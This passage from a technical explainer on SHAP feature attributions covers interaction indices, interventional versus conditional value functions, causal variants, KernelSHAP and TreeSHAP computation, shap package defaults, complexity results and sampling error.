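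The taxi ranking at least puts the right feature first, but it is easy to construct a game where the Shapley ranking doesn't. Suppose feature 1 is worth 5 on its own, and features 2 and 3 are worth 4 each. Adding either 2 or 3 to feature 1 leaves the value at 5, but 2 and 3 together are worth 10, as are all three. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so the best single feature comes last. No ranking could succeed here for every budget, though, because the best single feature isn't in the best pair.

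Fryer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the right answer was the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. Ranking features by their average absolute SHAP value put the wrong feature first. SAGE, which applies the Shapley value to the reduction in a model's error across a dataset, did not have this problem. SHAP measures how far a feature moves predictions, whether or not they become more accurate, so it is poorly suited to finding the features that improve them.

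### Shapley residuals

One response is to keep SHAP values but warn readers when the averaging has hidden something. SHAP values are easiest to interpret when each feature adds the same amount to every coalition, as in a linear model with independent features. Game theorists call a game with this property inessential. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues designed Shapley residuals to measure how far each feature departs from this property.

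With two features, the four coalitions are the corners of a square, and each edge represents one feature joining. To find the residual for a in the product example, we label each edge where a joins with what a adds, which is 0 when it joins the empty coalition and 12 when it joins b. We label the edges where b joins with 0. A least-squares fit then assigns values to the corners so that the differences along the edges match the labels as closely as possible. The fit assigns 6 to the corner where both features are present, which is a's SHAP value, but the difference along every edge differs from its label by 3. These four errors are the residual, and they would all be zero in an inessential game.

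Residuals can distinguish models that SHAP values cannot. Kumar and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ on an input where every feature equals 1, given that each feature averages 0. Every SHAP value is 1 in both models, but raising x₂ from 1 to 2 takes the first model's output from 3 to 4 and the second's from 3 to 5. All residuals are zero in the first model, while x₂ and x₃ have non-zero residuals in the second. The residual for the pair x₂ and x₃ is zero, so they interact with each other and not with x₁.

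The residual is hardly readable because it has an entry for every edge. The exact method is practical only up to 20 to 30 features, and at that limit the vectors have from about a million to a billion entries. Kumar and colleagues therefore report only the residual's overall size relative to the feature's contributions. A user can take this as a reason to distrust a SHAP value, but can't learn from it what to believe instead. Kumar and colleagues also warn that practitioners may misunderstand residuals, and they call for studies with users.

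### Giving interactions their own numbers

Another response is to report the joint effects separately. For features i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the interaction is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction between two features, given a coalition that contains neither, is what the pair adds beyond the sum of what each would add alone. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of this interaction over all such coalitions. In the product example, where both features average zero, the interaction is 12 and neither feature has an effect of its own.

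The office prediction also becomes easier to understand. Light contributes +0.16 alone, the hour contributes +0.01, and their interaction is 0.01 − 0.40 − 0.25 + 0.24 = −0.40. A light reading of 320 usually raises the predicted chance that someone is there, but at this hour it lowers it. SHAP assigns half of the −0.40 to light, which changes light's contribution from +0.16 to −0.04.

Calculating interaction indices exactly requires the value of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, reduce the computation with a method called ProxySHAP. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict v(S) from the list of features present. It then calculates the ensemble's interactions exactly and quickly. Because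 the ensemble only approximates the value function, an optional second step uses the same sample to estimate and correct its errors.

Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower error than the previous best methods, both with few model runs and with many. It also works with more than 1,000 features. The correction gets noisier as the number of features and the size of the interactions grow, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features or for very large samples. Without the correction, ProxySHAP is faster, but any errors in the imitation remain in the explanation.

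Even when interactions can be computed quickly, there are many of them to read. Ten features have 45 pairs and 120 triples, and 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs. Many of the interactions may be zero, particularly in the uncorrected version, where two features can interact only if they appear on the same path through a tree. Even so, someone who chose SHAP to get one number per feature now has to choose which values to look at from a much longer list.

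### When the numbers can be taken at face value

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) works out when this extra detail is unnecessary. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature. The curves can bend or jump, but in the basic version no feature changes another's effect. Extended versions add terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of features, and with enough terms a GAM can represent any function.

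A function can usually be split into such terms in many ways. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that each suitable value function, including both of the standard ones for SHAP, determines one split. A feature's SHAP value is then its own term, plus half of every pair term that includes it, a third of every triple term, and so on. Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided interactions equally in the same way, and Bordt and von Luxburg's result connects that division to a family of models that statisticians already knew how to plot and read.

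Because of this connection, interventional SHAP values exactly recover the curves of a GAM without interactions, even when the features are correlated. In a test on a GAM trained with census data, KernelSHAP's estimates for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve. However, a single SHAP value gives only the height of the curve at one point and contains no information about its slope there.

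The result also makes it easy to check for interactions by plotting one feature's SHAP values against the feature itself for many cases. In a GAM without interactions, cases with the same feature value must have the same SHAP value, so the points fall on a single curve. If they spread out vertically, the feature is interacting with others or the estimates are noisy.

For models with interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg propose n-Shapley values, which assign a separate value to each group of up to n features. Ordinary SHAP values are the case n = 1. With n = 2, pairwise interactions get their own terms, but interactions among three or more features are folded into the terms for single features and pairs. Separating every interaction requires setting n to the total number of features, which produces 1,023 terms for a model with ten features.

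The larger terms are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover checkerboard patterns, in which the output depends entirely on one joint interaction. With enough samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed smaller interactions that didn't exist.

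Training a GAM from the start avoids these problems. On four datasets, GAMs without interactions were fairly competitive in accuracy, though some model with interactions usually did slightly better on the more complex data. A model with heavy interaction can also be easy to explain. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case according to the most similar examples in its training data, showed a very high degree of interaction in these tests. Its SHAP values would be difficult to interpret, but people can follow its decision by looking at the examples it used.

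## How a feature is "removed", and why the choice changes the result

When a model's features are correlated, as a borrower's income and savings usually are, its SHAP values depend on how the software fills in the features it treats as absent. For example, when only income counts as known, the software has to fill in savings. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about where the filled-in values should come from.

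### Two ways to fill the gap

Let f be the model, x the case to explain and S the coalition of known features. Write x_S for the values of the known features and X_rest for randomly drawn values of the others. The interventional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

where E means the average over draws from the whole background dataset. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

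where the part after the vertical line restricts the draws to examples that match x on the features in S. For a borrower with a high income, the interventional function fills in the savings of any borrower, rich or poor. The conditional function fills in the savings of people with that income. Some papers call interventional values "marginal" and conditional values "observational".

Interventional software can take all the absent values from the same background example, which preserves the links among them, or draw each one separately. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a model that multiplies two features that are always either both 0 or both 1, equally often. The average prediction is 1/2 if both values come from the same example and 1/4 if the software draws them separately. When the model outputs 1, the two features' SHAP values therefore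 add up to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function. That function is hard to compute, so their KernelSHAP algorithm assumes that the features are independent and computes interventional values instead, even on correlated data. Kumar and colleagues report the same mismatch between definition and estimate in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method. The SHAP software for decision trees first estimated conditional values, using the training examples that reach each branch, and later gained an interventional version.

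Practice is still split between interventional and conditional Shapley values. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) describes the popular Python package shap as estimating mainly interventional values, and the package shapr as estimating conditional ones. *shapr* (2025), the paper on that package, attributes the continued use of interventional values to simpler computation and easy-to-use software.

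### A copied feature

In the earlier model f = a × b, a and b are independent and average zero. When a = 3 and b = 4, their SHAP values are both 6. Suppose the dataset also has a third feature, c, that is an exact copy of b, as when the same measurement is recorded in two columns. The model still computes a × b and ignores c.

With the conditional function, knowing either b or c reveals both. Feature a therefore adds 12 whenever it arrives after at least one of them, which happens in two-thirds of the orders, so its SHAP value is 8. Feature b adds 12 only if a has already arrived and c hasn't. That happens in one of the six orders, so b gets 2, and c gets 2 for the same reason.

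The model never uses c, yet c gets as much credit as b. Adding the copy also raises a's share from 6 to 8 and cuts the total for b and its copy from 6 to 4. If the dataset held nine identical columns of b, a would get 10.8. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas and point out that this affects audits. If b is a sensitive trait and c is an innocuous feature that matches it perfectly, two auditors who include different columns will report different numbers for what is effectively the same model.

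The interventional function gives c nothing, because changing c never changes the output. The SHAP values are 6, 6 and 0, and further copies would not alter them. However, a × b isn't the only model that fits these data. Here are two others, with the SHAP values of a, b and c in order:

| Model | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 8, 2, 2 | 6, 6, 0 |
| a(b + c)/2 | 8, 2, 2 | 6, 3, 3 |
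| ab + 10(b − c) | 8, 2, 2 | 6, 46, −40 |

All three models give the same output whenever b equals c, which is true of every real example. The conditional function runs them only on such inputs, so it returns the same values for all three. The interventional function also runs them on inputs where b is 4 and c comes from another example, so the term 10(b − c) is no longer zero. Since c averages zero, revealing b adds 40 through this term, and revealing c subtracts 40.

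The −40 correctly describes how the third model responds to c when b stays fixed. An engineer might want to know this, because the model's predictions will be badly wrong if the two columns ever stop matching. But it doesn't help explain why this case scored 12, since the extra term contributes nothing to any real prediction. The training data don't favour any of the three models, so which one an analyst gets depends on the learning algorithm.

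An analyst with correlated features therefore has to choose between values that credit features the model never uses and values that depend on off-distribution inputs, which Kumar and colleagues call a catch-22. The second option easily produces impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data in which the software can fill in "husband" as the relationship of someone known to be "never married". A model has learned little about such combinations, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary. Anyone who controls the model's output on such inputs can also make the explanation hide which features the model relies on.

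Treating b and c as a single player avoids the problem in this example. The software then fills them in together, and if it takes both values from the same background example, it never creates an input where they differ. Both value functions then give 6 to a and 6 to the pair for all three models. This works because one feature is an exact copy of the other. Features that are only partly correlated rarely fall into such clear groups. Also, an auditor who merges a sensitive trait with its stand-in can no longer see which one the model uses.

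### The case for breaking the correlations

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) base their case for the interventional function on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Observing that someone has a high income is evidence about their savings. But a bank clerk can type a high income into the loan model without changing the figure for savings, however closely income and savings are correlated in the world. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's true features from the numbers fed to the algorithm. Only the numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one of them without changing the rest.

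On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP values by the quantity they used as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional values more accurately.

They also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data with 3 and 10 features and real data from smartphone sensors. They took the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, and interventional values came closer to it than conditional ones. This result adds little to the argument, because in a linear model that formula is the interventional SHAP value, so the two had to match apart from sampling error.

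*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company's model that recommends every male applicant and no women. Among the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The model gives a man who lifts well a score of 1, compared with an average of 0.9. Every good lifter is a man, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. Conditional SHAP values therefore divide the gap equally, with 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting. Interventional values assign the whole 0.1 to being male. The conditional values would seriously mislead someone checking the model for discrimination.

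Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of how diabetes progresses. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional values for the other seven were also nonzero.

However, the interventional question is easy to overstate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes it as how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. But a SHAP value averages several such changes and need not equal any of them, as the product model showed.

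### The case for keeping them

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, accept Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition and treat the independence assumption as a flaw to fix. They warn that the assumption can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They object to the unrealistic inputs it creates. If the software feeds a loan model a combination of income and savings that nobody could have, we learn little about real applicants from the model's output.

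Conditional values are hard to estimate because they need a separate distribution for every set of known features, or about a thousand distributions for ten features. The simplest method, averaging the model's output over the training examples that exactly match the known features, fails on ordinary data. Suppose nobody else in the data has exactly this person's income, age or savings. Once any one feature is known, the only match is the person being explained. Whichever feature is added first then gets the entire gap between the average prediction and this person's prediction, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does.

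Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data has this effect on all ten features. Accepting near matches avoids the problem, but the SHAP values then depend on how near a match has to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose that threshold.

They also argue that conditional values violate additivity, but their example doesn't quite show this. They explain one model with only y as a feature, another with only x, and the sum of the two models with both. If x and y are players in all three games, y's shares in the separate models are 11.25 and 2, which add up to its share of 13.25 in the combined model, as additivity requires. The discrepancy arises because conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists, as in the example of the copied column.

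Aas and colleagues propose four ways to estimate the distributions:

- Assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, for which an exact formula gives the distribution of the absent features.
- Keep each feature's own distribution as it appears in the data, and assume a normal pattern only for the links between features (a Gaussian copula).
- Average over the training examples, with more weight on those closest to the case in the known features.
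- Use the weighted average when only a few features are known, and one of the first two methods otherwise.

In simulations with ten features whose distributions were skewed and had many extreme values, KernelSHAP's average error was 1.182, the tree software's was 1.181, and the best combined method's was 0.199. Aas and colleagues measured error as distance from the conditional SHAP values, just as Janzing and colleagues measured it as distance from the interventional ones. The simulations therefore show that the new methods estimate conditional values far better than KernelSHAP does, but they can't show that conditional values are the right ones to estimate.

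The choice of removal method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features describing customers' accounts, such as the average and maximum balance, and sorted the features into 12 groups of correlated ones. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk more than any other according to the conditional method, but lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP. A bank employee who saw only one of these results could not tell from it that the other method disagreed. No formula gives the true values for real data, so Aas and colleagues base their preference for the conditional result on their simulations.

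Later work added a second family of estimators, which train a regression model to predict v(S) directly instead of sampling the absent features. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* describes both approaches. With either one, the explanation depends on a second statistical model as well as the model being explained.

### Explaining the model or learning about the data

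Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that no single value function is right in general. They argue that interventional values suit people who want to know about a particular model, while conditional values suit people who want to learn about the process that produced the data. Lundberg, a co-author, had introduced the conditional definition three years earlier.

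A rejected loan applicant is in the first position. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values. They then reset up to ten features to their averages, in ranked order, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. As in the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, this is almost guaranteed mathematically, because on the log-odds scale that Chen and colleagues used, a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the prediction would fall if the feature were reset to its average.

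For the second position, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values spread the credit back over the group, and ranking by them recovered more of the 40 genes. But interventional values recovered the genes about as well when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while the preparation for conditional values took six hours on a laptop. This somewhat weakens the case for conditional values, since researchers can share credit among correlated features through their choice of model.

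Another example from Chen and colleagues supports giving credit to features the model doesn't use. They predicted mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with features in the model. If the omitted feature were race, that result could alert an auditor to a model that uses other features as stand-ins for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of correlations could do the same.

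In the moving company example, the auditor wants to know whether the model uses the applicant's sex, and conditional values obscure the answer. In the mortality example, the auditor already knows that the model doesn't use a trait and wants to know whether its output can track the trait anyway, but the trait's interventional value is zero by construction. An auditor could sensibly compute both kinds of value. If a report gives "SHAP values" without naming the value function, readers can't tell which question was being addressed.

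### Compared with whom?

Even with the interventional function, SHAP values depend on the background data. In the product model, moving the averages of a and b from zero to 1 and 2 changed the SHAP values from 6 and 6 to 6 and 4.

Merrick and Taly centre their approach on the comparison with the background. They prove that an interventional SHAP value is an average of simpler values, each of which explains how the case differs from a single background example. A SHAP value therefore always explains why the model gave this output rather than the outputs it gave for the background examples, and they want the analyst to choose those examples deliberately. For instance, a teacher explaining why an essay received a B+ would do better to compare it with essays that received an A− than with the whole class.

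They apply this to an applicant whose predicted risk of default was 0.28, high enough for rejection. The average risk was 0.14 among all applicants and 0.05 among those the model would accept.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
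| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first comparison, debt, credit score and income seem to have had no part in the rejection, but in the second they account for about a third of the total. The second comparison is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know, since most of the people in the first were rejected too.

A poor choice of background can dominate the explanation. Merrick and Taly explained an income prediction using background values drawn evenly from each feature's whole range. More than 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains, and neither did the person in question, but almost every artificial background example had some. Capital gains received a SHAP value of −0.79, while no other feature's value was larger than 0.04 in either direction.

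Averaging over the background can also hide large differences between the individual comparisons. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day had a SHAP value of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, yet it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single background input. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, and these effects mostly cancelled in the average. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of attributions across the comparisons, or clustering the comparisons, before relying on the average.

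Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference input, called a baseline. They prove that their version, Baseline Shapley, is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms about the model itself. Two of these are that changing a feature's units must not affect its attribution, and that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Replacing the second axiom with a different one makes integrated gradients the only method that qualifies, so the uniqueness depends on which axioms one accepts.

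The theorem also takes the baseline as given. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. For example, a loan applicant can be compared with a baseline of the same age, so age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. They admit that the user must then choose a baseline and interpret the result in light of it, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another. A single baseline doesn't prevent unrealistic inputs either. With a baseline of zero for all three features in the copied-column example, the software still runs the model on b = 4 and c = 0.

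### Adding causal knowledge

Neither value function accounts for which features cause which. Frye and colleagues add this information in their asymmetric Shapley values, which use the conditional function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for all the information it carries about later features, which leaves an effect with credit only for what it adds.

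This means giving up the symmetry axiom, which Frye and colleagues do deliberately. Sundararajan and Najmi had noticed that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem needs symmetry, although Lundberg and Lee had called it redundant. For example, an attribution that always adds features in one fixed order has all three properties Lundberg and Lee require but usually differs from the Shapley value.

Suppose an analyst knows that b causes its copy c. Three of the six orders put b before c, and averaging over only those three gives a, b and c SHAP values of 8, 4 and 0. The copy no longer gets credit, but Kumar and colleagues also expected a and b to return to their values without the copy, which were 6 and 6. Feature a still gains from the extra column because it comes after b in two of the three permitted orders, compared with one of two without the copy.

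Frye and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Interventional values, averaged over the data, showed that the network depended more on marital status than on relationship, a closely related feature. Conditional values were equal for the two features. When Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, sex received the largest value, although its ordinary SHAP value was fairly small. Sex now got credit for what it reveals about marital status, occupation and working hours. Its value therefore shows how much sex alone helps predict income through this model, which doesn't mean that the network relies heavily on the sex column.

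Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" means that someone sets the features in S to these values in the real world and lets the consequences follow. For example, making it winter would lower the temperature, but heating the air would not change the season. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for the numbers fed to the algorithm, where changing one number has no effect on the others. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the world, so a feature can get credit for effects that pass through other features.

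Heskes and colleagues' main example is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, which was low for October but high for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Interventional values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. Asymmetric values mostly emphasized the season. Causal values credited both temperature and season, and differed between the two days. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, but they had not tested this on users and call for user studies.

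To compute causal values, the analyst doesn't need a complete map of causes, only a causal order for groups of features and, for each group, a judgment about whether its members are correlated because they share a hidden cause or because they influence one another. The analyst can't determine this from data on the features alone. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal models that produce the same correlations, and conditional values, unlike causal ones, are identical for all four.

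Assuming a causal order can change the result even when neither feature affects the other. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature's SHAP value is 1/4. If the analyst states that the first feature comes before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2. Causal values stay at 1/4 each as long as the analyst averages over both orders.

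Causal knowledge doesn't remove the problem of off-distribution inputs either. Suppose again that b causes c, and take the model ab + 10(b − c). Setting b changes c to match, but setting c leaves b unchanged and creates a mismatch that never occurs in the training data. The causal SHAP values are 6, 26 and −20, which are less extreme than the interventional 6, 46 and −40 but still depend on a term that is zero for every real case. Also restricting the orders so that b always comes before c avoids these inputs and gives 8, 4 and 0.

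In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of filling in absent features on five datasets, including real financial transactions, and also showed the results to fraud analysts. They left out causal values because these need assumptions or additional models that systems producing explanations within milliseconds often can't support. No method did best on every automated measure of quality. Methods that concentrated credit on a few features tended to give explanations that changed more in response to small changes in the input than methods that spread credit more widely.

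## How software computes SHAP values, and how stable the results are

An exact SHAP value requires v(S) for every coalition, and d features form 2^d coalitions. With 30 features, that is about a billion. Each v(S) is also an average over the background data, so using 100 background examples would mean running the model more than 100 billion times to explain one prediction. Software avoids this by sampling coalitions, as KernelSHAP does, or by using the structure of a particular kind of model, as TreeSHAP does for decision trees.

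### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee turned the calculation into a regression, which works for any model:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. Estimate v(S) for each sampled coalition by filling in the absent features from the background data.
3. Fit a formula that predicts v(S) by adding one number for each feature in S to a base value. Some coalitions count for more than others in the fit.
4. Report the fitted numbers as the SHAP values.

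In step 3, the weight of a coalition is

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features gets 70 times as much weight as a coalition of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and the full one, which forces the fit to match both the average prediction and the actual prediction, so completeness holds. In practice, programmers can replace infinity with a large constant such as a million, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes, or use the two constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns.

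The earlier product model, with averages of 1 and 2, shows how the regression works. Its values of v(S) were 2 with nothing known, 6 with a, 4 with b and 12 with both. The base value must be 2, and the numbers for a and b must add up to 10. Matching the two single-feature coalitions perfectly would require 4 for a and 2 for b, which add up to 6. The least-squares fit splits the missing 4 equally and gives 6 and 4, the exact SHAP values.

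If the sample leaves out some coalitions, the fit gives only an estimate of the SHAP values. Every sampled coalition helps estimate every feature's value, so KernelSHAP usually needs fewer model runs than methods that sample each feature's contributions separately. Merrick and Taly describe a common variant that draws coalitions in proportion to their weights and then counts them equally in the regression.

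### TreeSHAP

A decision tree sends each case through a series of splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents an algorithm that uses this structure to avoid sampling. To find v(S), the algorithm follows the case's own branch wherever the tree splits on a feature in S. Where the tree splits on a feature outside S, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way.

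Repeating this for every coalition of d features would take 2^d passes. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of all coalitions that would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the D² to D.

This version of TreeSHAP is called path-dependent. The running time of the later, interventional version also grows in proportion to the size of the background dataset. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives the first complete proof that the interventional version works, partly so that practitioners don't treat it as "a black box to explain a black box".

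The path-dependent version was meant to compute conditional values, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that it doesn't. The paper uses a dataset of six training examples with two features, (x₁, x₂). Two of the examples are (0, 0), two are (1, 1), and the other two are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose a tree outputs 6 when both features are 0, and 0 otherwise. The average prediction is 2, so explaining an output of 6 means dividing 4 units between the features.

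| Calculation | v(S), only x₁ known | v(S), only x₂ known | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Interventional | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₁ first | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₂ first | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The two features have identical roles in the model and the data, but the path-dependent values favour whichever feature the tree splits on first. If that is x₁ and only x₂ is known, the algorithm gives the two x₁ branches equal weight because three training examples went each way, even though two of the three examples with x₂ = 0 have x₁ = 0. Two trees that give the same output for every input can therefore get different SHAP values. Running the software for longer doesn't remove the difference, since there is no sampling error to reduce.

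### What the shap package does by default

The general interface of the Python package shap automatically chooses an algorithm based on the model and the method of hiding features. The documentation for KernelExplainer, the package's version of KernelSHAP, gives a default budget of 2,048 evaluations plus two for each feature. This covers every coalition when the model has up to 11 features, but only about 0.2% of them when it has 20.

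Since version 0.47.0, KernelExplainer has kept only the top ten features by default. If a model has 30 features, at least 20 of them get a SHAP value of exactly zero, however many coalitions the user samples. A reader unaware of this setting could easily conclude that the model ignores those features.

According to SHAP's documentation, the default setting of TreeExplainer, its explainer for tree models, is "auto", which computes interventional values if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values otherwise. Two analysts can therefore run the same package on the same model and case and get different kinds of SHAP value if only one of them supplies background data. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background examples for interventional values.

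By default, SHAP values for some classifiers, including those built with the XGBoost library, are in log-odds rather than probabilities. A SHAP value of 1 on that scale raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

### Which SHAP values can be computed exactly

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem. The #P-hard problems, which include counting the solutions to certain puzzles, are generally thought to be even harder.

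Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when features are independent, computing a model's SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing its average output. The average can be computed from the SHAP values because, by completeness, subtracting them all from the prediction leaves the average. Computing SHAP values from averages is possible because the Shapley formula depends only on the totals of v(S) over all coalitions of the same size. Changing the features' probabilities changes the known proportions in which these totals combine to give the average output. For n features, computing the average under n + 1 suitable settings of the probabilities gives enough equations to solve for the totals.

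With independent features, SHAP values can be computed efficiently for linear regression, decision trees and additive tree ensembles. Computing them is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units and even for logistic regression. The proof for logistic regression shows that a method for computing the model's average output could also be used to count the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. This result applies to predicted probabilities. On the log-odds scale, logistic regression is linear, so its SHAP values are easy to compute.

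Conditional values are much harder to compute. If the distribution is simply the training data, computing them is #P-hard even for a model that just outputs one of its features. Therefore, no modification of path-dependent TreeSHAP can compute exact conditional values in polynomial time unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended the analysis to interventional values and to values that use a single baseline input:

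| Model | Interventional or single-baseline values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add up tree outputs | tractable | hard, unless features are independent |
| Tree ensembles that output a class chosen by vote | hard | hard |
| Sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks | hard | hard |

The tractable cases remain tractable with correlated features if a hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences with unobserved states, describes the features' distribution. In one hardness proof, Marzouk and colleagues build a neural network that imitates a weighted vote. Computing its SHAP values would show whether a given voter can ever change the result, a problem already known to be hard. TreeSHAP avoids the difficulty with voting ensembles when it explains the trees' summed output instead of the final label.

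Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied what makes SHAP values hard to compute for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing interventional values stays hard even if the network has a small, fixed number of layers, but becomes tractable if layer width is bounded. They also proved that many processors in parallel can compute SHAP values for linear models and tree ensembles extremely quickly.

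Because of these hardness results, software for neural networks has to approximate SHAP values. The results all concern exact values in the worst case, so good estimates may still be possible for a particular network.

### Sampling error

SHAP values vary for at least three reasons: the software samples coalitions, analysts encode features differently, and explanation methods measure different things. More computation reduces only the variation from sampling.

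In the product model where both features average zero, a adds 12 in one order and 0 in the other. A program that picks orders at random will estimate a's SHAP value as 6 on average. The standard error is 0.6 after 100 draws and 0.3 after 400, since halving the error takes four times as many draws.

Better sampling can reduce error more than extra draws. In this example, if the program runs each order together with its reverse, every pair averages exactly 6 and the error disappears. Pairing rarely removes all the error in real models, but it often reduces it. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features by default. For more features, it combines exact calculations with paired sampling.

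According to *FastSHAP* (2021), KernelSHAP's estimates are unbiased in experiments but often need many samples. Merrick and Taly put confidence intervals around their own estimates, but warn that using these intervals with KernelSHAP assumes, without proof, that its estimates are unbiased.

FastSHAP trains a separate model to predict SHAP values, so each new explanation takes a single pass and arrives in milliseconds. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used it to compare eight ways of filling in absent features, and checked its predictions against KernelSHAP with a large number of samples. The match was best with an all-zero baseline, where the two methods agreed on the top feature about 90% of the time.

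The background data are usually a sample too. In the linear model 2a + 3b, a had an average of 1 and a SHAP value of 4. If a's average in the background sample were 1.2, its SHAP value would be 3.6. Using more background examples would correct this error, but sampling more coalitions would not.

Even exact SHAP values describe a model that would have been different with other training data. RuleSHAP, which Marjolein Fokkema developed with Giorgio Spadaccini and Mark van de Wiel, measures this uncertainty. RC Trust's *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference* (2026) presents it as a new prediction algorithm, so researchers use it in place of their existing model. RuleSHAP combines tree ensembles with Bayesian regression, which produces a range of plausible models and therefore a range for each SHAP value.

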